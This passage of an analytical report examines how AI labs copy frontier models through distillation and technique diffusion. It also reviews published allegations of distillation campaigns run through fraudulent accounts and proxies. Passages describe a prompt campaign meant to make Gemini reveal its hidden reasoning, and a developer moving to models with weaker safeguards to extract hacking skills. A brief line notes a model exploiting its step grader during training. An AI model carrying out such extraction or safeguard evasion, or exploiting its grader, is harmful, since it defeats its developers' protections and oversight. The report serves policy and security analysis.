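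When a closed model hides its reasoning, a follower can also reconstruct plausible reasoning from the model's answers. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a student model did better when trained on the answers with reconstructed reasoning than on the answers alone. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less efficient, but it didn't prevent copying in these experiments, which all used maths problems and small student models.

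### How much compute does distillation save?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation lets a developer get close to the same broad capability with several times less compute, though it called this a weak guess from patchy evidence. The saving can be much larger on single benchmarks. Epoch calculated that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores than they would have without R1, and orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores. Because these savings differed so much, Epoch was suspicious of any figure based on one benchmark and looked for models that had kept about 95% of their performance across many.

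Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound for distillation's contribution. Epoch also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Using fewer tokens is a different saving from using fewer parameters, and Epoch isn't sure how either translates into compute.

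An outsider might save less than these cases suggest, because OpenAI could give its mini models full access to the teacher, including its probabilities. The R1 case is closer to a follower's position. Epoch says R1's students learned from its token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, which an outsider could do with any teacher whose reasoning was visible.

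Epoch adds that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall. It also notes that leaders could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Epoch doubts that distillation, even with a several-fold saving, could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### What imitation can't supply

A student needs enough capacity to hold what it copies. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad set of capabilities, and GPQA scores do fall from the largest Qwen student to the smallest, which supports this view. A follower can avoid the problem by training a large student, but it must then pay to pre-train a large model.

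A stronger teacher isn't always a better one. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. One likely cause is that the teacher's solutions are too unlike anything the student would write. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) tested a remedy using several R1 solutions to each maths problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on the solution to which it already assigned the highest probability. It scored four points higher on average than with standard distillation. All the solutions came from the same teacher, so the improvement came from a better match with the student.

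Imitation also limits the student to practising in situations that its teacher got into. In a long task, such as fixing a bug across many files, the student will sooner or later make a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made, which puts it in a position that none of its examples cover. Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the student on its own attempts, mistakes included. A rival's model can't generate these attempts for the student, because the method compares the probability the student assigns to each attempt now with the probability it assigned when it produced the attempt. Interconnects notes that generating the attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

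The teacher can still advise the student, though. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student could consult a stronger model while practising long tasks, then took the test without it. The student succeeded on 59.8% of the test tasks after training that scored its own attempts in light of the advice, 55.4% after training to imitate the responses it had produced with the adviser's help, and 47.5% after training with ordinary rewards alone. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, but the student needed training on its own attempts to get the rest.

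### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that copies everything also copies its teacher's errors, so the teacher's capabilities seem to set a rough upper limit on the student's, as Gudibande and colleagues thought. But a developer can discard the errors. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems in a typical single attempt, but for 90% of the problems it got at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. A developer with an answer key could keep only the correct attempts, including solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong, and the student might learn to solve those problems more reliably than R1 does. DeepSeek filtered its examples this way and its students still fell short of R1, but they were all smaller than R1. A follower could also combine examples from several teachers, each the best at something, and add its own reinforcement learning.

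In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert gives Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's middle-sized model, as an example of a student that passed its teacher. Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a time, around version 3.5 as Lambert remembers it. Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic, and argues from it that a Chinese model could in principle pass the US frontier by distilling from US models. Lambert considers this unlikely and says it would depend a lot on release times.

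Sonnet is a weak precedent for a follower because Anthropic owned both models. Lambert says Sonnet learned from internal checkpoints of Opus (versions saved during training), and these may have been better than any Opus that customers could use. If so, Sonnet surpassed the released Opus but not necessarily the checkpoints it learned from. An outside follower could have learned only from the released Opus.

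### How short could the copying delay be?

Even if a follower already has a good base model when the leader releases a better model, it still has to collect the new model's outputs, train on them and test the result. These steps can overlap only partly.

Collecting the data needn't take long. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a thousand simultaneous conversations would produce 4.3 billion tokens in a day, as many as the R1 examples contain. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. Ten thousand conversations could produce those 200 billion tokens in about five days. Limits on accounts would slow a follower down, but it could start training on whatever data it had collected.

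According to DeepSeek, training R1-Zero, a version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took 198 hours on 512 chips. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating the fine-tuning data took the equivalent of another ten. The total of about 12 days excludes failed runs and the training of the base model, which DeepSeek already had.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could take much longer, and more chips would help only up to a point. R1-Zero's training took 650 rounds, averaging 18 minutes each. In each round, the latest version of the model produced a new batch of attempts. If each attempt were a two-hour software task, 650 rounds would take 54 days even with unlimited chips, because one round has to finish before the next begins. Developers can use fewer rounds or let them overlap, but either lowers the quality of the training somewhat. Good examples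 from a teacher may also reduce the number of rounds a student needs.

The time needed for testing is harder to estimate. The final checks before release are probably quick compared with the experiments needed to choose the training data. Since a teacher's outputs can make a student worse, the follower has to try different selections and mixtures, and each trial needs a training run and an evaluation. Lambert calls this "fundamentally a research problem". According to Epoch, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A follower that has done this work for the leader's previous model can reuse most of what it learned, so its second copy should take less time to make than its first.

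With a suitable base model and a tested recipe, the minimum time is probably a few weeks for skills that the student can practise quickly, and two months or more for long tasks. It is longer if the leader's new model is better because of its pre-training. Post-training on the outputs wouldn't fully close that gap, so the follower would also need a new base model. Training one would take three months by Epoch's illustrative figure, which is most of a four-month lag.

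## Which techniques do followers copy, and must they wait for a release?

Besides training on a model's outputs, a follower can learn how the leader trained the model and run the same kind of training itself. This know-how spreads in several ways, most of which are available before the leader's release or are unrelated to it.

| Route | When the follower can start | Does it have to wait for the release? |
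|---|---|---|
| Published paper | When the paper appears | Only if the leader publishes both together |
| Open weights | When the developer posts them | Yes |
| Demonstration that something works | When the leader announces its results | No, only for the announcement |
| Staff who change employer | When they join | No |
| Leaks | When the information gets out | No |
| Training data from a shared supplier | When the leader's exclusive rights end | No |

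A technique can be published years before a product uses it, or never. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. OpenAI has never published the full method behind its first reasoning model.

Leaders often announce results before releasing the model, so a follower that needs only the announcement can start early. If the announcement comes $c$ months before the release, the follower's internal lag is $h-c+d$ and its measured lag is $d-c$. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, so a follower that needed seven months from the announcement would have had a measured lag of about three months. To slow this follower down, OpenAI would have had to delay the announcement as well as the release.

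### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Reasoning models are the clearest case of followers copying a technique after a demonstration. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first of them, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI explained that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to think through a problem before answering. It said that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when it got stuck. Two charts showed o1's AIME scores rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for training and one for answering. OpenAI also printed the model's reasoning on several hard problems.

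Rivals now knew the general method and had evidence that spending more on it would keep helping, but they didn't know the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning traces from users, showing them a model-generated summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens, which the programmer Simon Willison found frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

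When OpenAI announced o1, it gave customers only o1-preview, an early version. Most of the scores it published were for a better version of o1 that it did not release until December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement. The table compares the four models on AIME, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces, a competitive programming site that rates its contestants.

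| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, released September 2024 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 1,258 |
| o1, announced September 2024 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 1,673 |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2 | 75.7 | 2,061 |
| DeepSeek-R1, released January 2025 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 |

The RLHF Book course lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". R1 was about level with the December o1 on maths and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers. It was well behind on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall (30% against o1's 47%), and on Aider, which tests code editing (53% against 62%).

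R1's measured lag was about five weeks, counting from the December version. But OpenAI already had a comparable model in September. R1 beat that model by five points on AIME and trailed it by six on GPQA. The internal lag was therefore at least four months, plus however long OpenAI had been using the model before announcing it.

### How DeepSeek worked out the rest

DeepSeek says it achieved this result through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes starting from the company's own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and using its own algorithm. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known solution or by running tests on the code, and another for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. With no worked examples to imitate, it went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced. During training, its answers grew longer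 without any instruction to do so, and it began to recheck its own steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand long examples before reinforcement learning. It got some of these examples by prompting models for detailed answers, but did not say which models it used. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

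DeepSeek tried two other approaches that failed. One used a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was right, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. The other used tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. OpenAI's announcement evidently didn't include enough detail for DeepSeek to avoid these failures.

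DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model without the announcement, though perhaps later, since it already had the base model, the algorithm and some experience of reinforcement learning on maths. Epoch AI suggests that breakthroughs can have a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put much more effort into something once they know it is possible. The timing of rivals' releases fits that explanation. Moonshot launched a maths model, K0-math, in November 2024. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, K0-math reached 83% of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, in Moonshot's own tests. A later Moonshot reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, came out on the same day as R1 and also relied on reinforcement learning at scale.

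Copying also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had the technique months before DeepSeek released R1, even though it didn't release its own first reasoning model until February 2025, after R1.

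### AlphaFold 2: copying a model nobody could use

The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 had even less information. Google DeepMind announced its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, but outsiders couldn't run the model. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew the model's main types of component and that it went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure. They did not know the exact architecture, the quantity that training minimised or the training tricks. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their paper on their own model, RoseTTAFold.

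RoseTTAFold's predictions were scored on how closely they matched real protein shapes, and averaged 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, as read off a chart by Epoch AI. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. Closing the ten-point gap probably required details that DeepMind hadn't yet published, though more compute might have helped too.

The seven months in this case are counted from a demonstration. Distillation can't have contributed much, because the academics had no access to the model. DeepMind could have delayed them only by keeping its results secret. So a follower can achieve a seven-month lag without using the leader's outputs, at least for a small, specialised model.

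### Staff, leaks and shared suppliers

Researchers who change employers can pass on what announcements leave out, including what didn't work, and the new employer can benefit before the old one has released anything. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much, because people also move in the other direction. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Staff moves probably spread techniques more among the leading US labs than from those labs to China.

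Leaks can let followers start even earlier. The press began reporting on a reasoning project at OpenAI, code-named Q* and later Strawberry, in November 2023, almost ten months before the release of o1. These reports gave rivals a hint of the direction but hardly any detail about the method.

Followers can also buy data from the leaders' suppliers. Developers buy examples of good work from data companies, which may sell to several of them. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article based on conversations in Beijing, gives an off-the-record account of these sales. A leading developer might pay about $10 million for a dataset and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax then allegedly buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. The article's sources said this worked better than distillation,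 and that some developers combine the two.

If the account is right, rivals can buy the same data as soon as the leader's exclusivity ends. Suppose a leader buys a dataset in January with two months' exclusivity and releases the resulting model in June. Its rivals can buy the data in March, and a later release would not delay them. A follower's pass-through is therefore 0 for anything it learns this way, or from staff or leaks. But the evidence for these routes is mostly hearsay, so their importance is hard to judge.

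### How much are techniques worth compared with compute?

If techniques account for only a small part of what makes a model good, copying them can't explain much of a short lag. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated their contribution using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted

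$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the model's training compute. The term $\delta$ is the same for all models from one period and captures progress shared across the field. The term $\nu$ is the same for all models from one developer and captures its "secret sauce", and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. An effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress had a $\delta$ of 0.692 by the last period, and $\beta_c$ was 0.789, so it was worth as much as multiplying compute by $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5.

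Over roughly the same time, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best late model. On these figures, a follower that copied every shared technique but couldn't buy more compute would have fallen far behind the frontier. Some techniques also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a follower with less compute gains less by copying them. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example.

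Technique mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, with shared progress and secret sauce contributing about equally. Part of this fall may be due to distillation, since Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as secret sauce. The model at the end of the fall was Minitron 4B, a small model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and retraining it by distillation. Its compute figure is too low to include the larger model's training.

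The estimates for individual developers are rough. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. OpenAI's coefficient implies a factor of about ten, but its standard error is nearly as large as the coefficient, so the study doesn't establish whether OpenAI had much of a proprietary advantage for others to copy.

Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten such models, including o1, progress at the frontier looked less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. o1 is thus an exception to the general finding, because it used a new technique that made a big difference at the frontier and that followers reproduced in months.

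### Do developers catch up where they trail?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked directly for evidence of followers catching up. They used LM Arena, a site that rates models by having people vote on which of two gave the better answer. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories such as coding, maths and creative writing.

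For each new release, they compared the developer's improvement in a category, $\Delta\theta$, with its earlier gap $g$ to the best rival in that category:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta + \gamma + \beta g + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ accounts for each developer's usual progress in each category, and $\gamma$ for everyone's progress in that category in that quarter. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.48, so a gap ten points larger was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the top model to the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the distance to the fiftieth fell by 66%.

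One would expect this whether developers copied whatever their rivals did better or never copied anything. In the theoretical model that Raman and colleagues use, developers catch up because of diminishing returns, which mean that a developer gains more from working on something the weaker it is at it. They found that developers improved most in categories where they themselves were weak, rather than in those where a rival was unusually strong, which fits diminishing returns better than copying. Raman and colleagues make no claim about causes, and their ratings cover only released models, so the narrowing is in the measured gaps between those models.

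Developers also kept some of their own strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was better or worse than its overall level would predict in every quarter. These differences should have faded if developers were copying everything from a single leader.

### Followers that build on other followers

When one follower releases open weights, many others can build on its work. *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after R1 came out, researchers commonly trained new reasoning models on its traces. The paper considers this reliance on existing models a critical limitation.

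Chinese companies reportedly rely on DeepSeek too. People in the industry told AI Proem that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek-V3 and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on DeepSeek-V3.2. One said that months of in-house experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The newsletter did not verify these claims and cites evidence that complicates them. Moonshot started from its own base model and trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens, so it probably took DeepSeek's design rather than the trained weights. Kimi K2.5 also scores higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the ECI, which would be unlikely if Moonshot had only repackaged DeepSeek's work.

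US companies also build on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. One example is Composer 2, a programming model from the US company Cursor. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes how Cursor took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, continued pre-training on mostly code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, seven weeks after Moonshot released K2.5. It scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 47.9 for Cursor's previous model.

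Cursor's launch post didn't mention Kimi. A co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, also used a Kimi model. It built its first in-house model, Tenet, on Kimi K3 within about five weeks of K3's launch, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

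Cursor and Harvey make products and aren't leaders in the sense used here. But Epoch AI notes that the leaders can copy followers too, especially open ones, and still read the academic literature. When a follower publishes its methods and weights soon after finishing a model, the leaders have almost no wait. They can adopt a good idea from DeepSeek within weeks and run it with more compute, which limits how far copying can close the gap.

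Dependence on release dates passes along these chains. Suppose each month's delay by the US leader sets DeepSeek back $a$ months, and each month's delay by DeepSeek sets back a company that builds on its models by $b$ months. The company's pass-through from the US leader by this route is then $ab$. If DeepSeek's pass-through is one half, a company that depends entirely on DeepSeek ($b = 1$) also has a pass-through of one half. If DeepSeek doesn't depend on the US leader's release dates ($a = 0$), the company doesn't depend on them through this route either, however much it copies from DeepSeek.

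The chain can lead back to the US. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods, though not necessarily illegal ones, to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Beijing rejects such accusations as groundless. If this one is correct, Harvey's model depended on when Anthropic released Fable, even though Harvey built it on a Chinese model.

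## What evidence is there that followers train on the outputs of released models?

A follower could collect a few billion tokens from a rival's model in days. Most of the evidence that followers train on such outputs comes from the companies whose models they allegedly copied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see which accounts send requests to their models, but they usually can't see what the account holders do with the answers. An accusation of copying can therefore mix up three claims that need different evidence: that a developer had access to a model, trained on its outputs, and improved its own model as a result.

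| Evidence | Access to the model | Training on its outputs | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's records of accounts and requests | Good | Indirect, unless the follower also runs its training work through the leader's model | None |
| The follower's own papers | Good | Good, but often only for small models | Only if they give scores with and without the data |
| The style of the follower's model, or the name it gives itself | Weak | Weak | None |

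### OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News of "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, reports that Microsoft researchers had already noticed bulk collection of data through OpenAI's API (the interface that lets software send requests to a model) in 2024, which was early enough for DeepSeek to use the data for R1 if it was responsible.

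Fortune (2025) suggested that DeepSeek might have trained R1 on questions and answers from o1. Although OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, the visible answers went step by step, and DeepSeek had four months between o1-preview and R1 to use them. But Fortune noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove this without DeepSeek's internal data. Nearly every later accusation has the same problem, because a leader can show that an account downloaded a million answers, but those answers could have gone into a training set, a comparison test or a product.

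The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation.

OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. It said an internal review had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were reaching OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. Everyday use of a rival's model wouldn't explain automated collection through hidden channels. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, notes that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model at the time. If the outputs were for that model, DeepSeek was still relying on OpenAI a year after R1.

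Mahmood (2026), a director at the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that, besides accusing DeepSeek, OpenAI had reported similar behaviour by "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university labs. The memo also described developers using OpenAI's models to filter training data and to replace human feedback, as well as imitating the models' answers.

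### What Google and Anthropic reported in February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts covered so many subjects that Google thought the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so this is evidence of an attempt, but perhaps not of a successful one. Google named nobody, and said such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world.

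Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's answer). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, although it has had most of the public attention.

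Anthropic expressed high confidence about who was behind each campaign. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched request metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It identified MiniMax through similar metadata and technical infrastructure, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap. Other companies had sometimes seen the same users on their own systems. These are good grounds for saying who had access, but Anthropic described the matches without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them.

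The content of the requests is further evidence of their purpose. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a set of criteria, as a grader does in reinforcement learning. Ordinary customers have little use for either in bulk. DeepSeek also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

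CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It argues that, even divided among the three companies, this would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, though DeepSeek's reported average example length implies 4.3 billion. The argument is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. If the average exchange was the same length for each company, MiniMax collected roughly 120 billion to 310 billion tokens, about 20 to 50 times Epoch's estimate. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion, less than either figure for R1.

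### How fast MiniMax switched to a new Claude model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not name either model.

MiniMax began collecting the outputs of Anthropic's new model within a day of its release, so it evidently had the accounts, prompts and software ready. This is the most direct public observation of how an alleged copier reacts to a release. If Anthropic had released the model a month later, MiniMax would have begun learning from it a month later.

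An extra month of waiting for the new model might not have set MiniMax back a full month. It was already collecting from Claude before the release, and more than half of its traffic didn't move to the new model. It could have kept collecting from the older models while it waited, so it would have lost only the additional benefit of training on the new model's outputs. That loss might be large for skills the older models lacked, and almost nothing for routine data cleaning.

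The evidence that MiniMax was distilling is the volume of requests, their focus on coding and tool use, and the match with the product roadmap. Its quick switch to the new model doesn't prove this on its own, because ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out. Anthropic didn't say whether MiniMax postponed its own launch to use the new data. If MiniMax did, the leader's release date would have directly set the follower's.

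### Alibaba and the September report

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic wrote that distillation was a way to speed up China's progress towards the capabilities of Mythos Preview.

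By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba and was accusing seven Chinese developers. It made these claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report mostly about hacking, fraud and other misuse. The table gives Anthropic's counts, with daily averages calculated from them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
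| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | – |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June count averages 640,000 a day, well under half the later average. Either Alibaba's campaign grew or Anthropic got better at finding it. The totals for different developers aren't comparable because they cover different periods. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

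Not all of these exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as those of their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been testing Claude without knowing it. Testers can avoid this by running the open weights themselves.

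In some of the traffic, Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and to work on model architecture. Followers can therefore depend on a released model for engineering help as well as training data, and a later release would delay both.

Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce better versions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use this way. Real coding sessions are valuable for training because they contain the kinds of problems that customers bring.

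### Did the outputs reach the training runs?

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train versions 3.5 through 3.7 of its Qwen models. It doesn't explain how it knows which versions were trained on them. Anthropic may have seen some of the process because Alibaba used Claude while developing its models.

The evidence is more direct for SenseTime and Zhipu. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already extracted, processing 770,609 exchanges this way in ten days, and to score and filter other training data. Both developers did some of their training work on Anthropic's own systems. If Anthropic's attribution is right, this is good evidence that the outputs were used for training. But it doesn't show how much the models improved.

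SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A developer that relied only on such purchases would never appear in Anthropic's account records, so the detected exchanges probably undercount the data available to followers. A follower that buys transcripts still has to wait for a model's release, because nobody can sell conversations with a model that customers can't yet use.

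### Which models did followers go after?

All the campaigns in the September report targeted generally available models. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the public. This is consistent with a follower's capability being tied to the leader's release dates, but it is weak evidence because a follower without access has little opportunity to try. It also counts somewhat against the idea that followers routinely obtain restricted models' outputs before general release, though Anthropic may have failed to detect some attempts.

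Followers sometimes chose an older model over the newest one they could reach. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. For hacking skills, Fable's release date therefore mattered less than the strength of its safeguards.

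The report doesn't support the Trump administration's claim in July that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from Fable. By Anthropic's account, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus models. The only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic describes is Zhipu's. Anthropic published a selection of cases, so it may have left out evidence about Moonshot and Fable, but the accusation about Fable has less public support than the one about Opus.

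Anthropic also has a stake in these findings. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February report, it argued that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the restrictions have failed. This stake is a reason to want independent confirmation, particularly of claims about how much the followers gained.

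### What the US government has found

The White House endorsed the companies' accusations in a memo of 23 April 2026. The memo, as quoted by Lawfare, describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the memo may partly repeat what the companies had told the government.

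The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a more detailed advisory on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

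The agencies seem to have had sources besides Anthropic. They named StepFun, which is not among the seven companies Anthropic named, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. They also covered the models of four US developers. Their start date of late 2024 is consistent with what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw. However, the agencies' figures of "billions" and "millions" are too vague to check against Anthropic's counts.

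SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than that the companies collected outputs, and records of access alone can't support it, because a developer could collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

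### Evidence in Chinese documents

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe researchers using US models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the data for smaller Chinese models.

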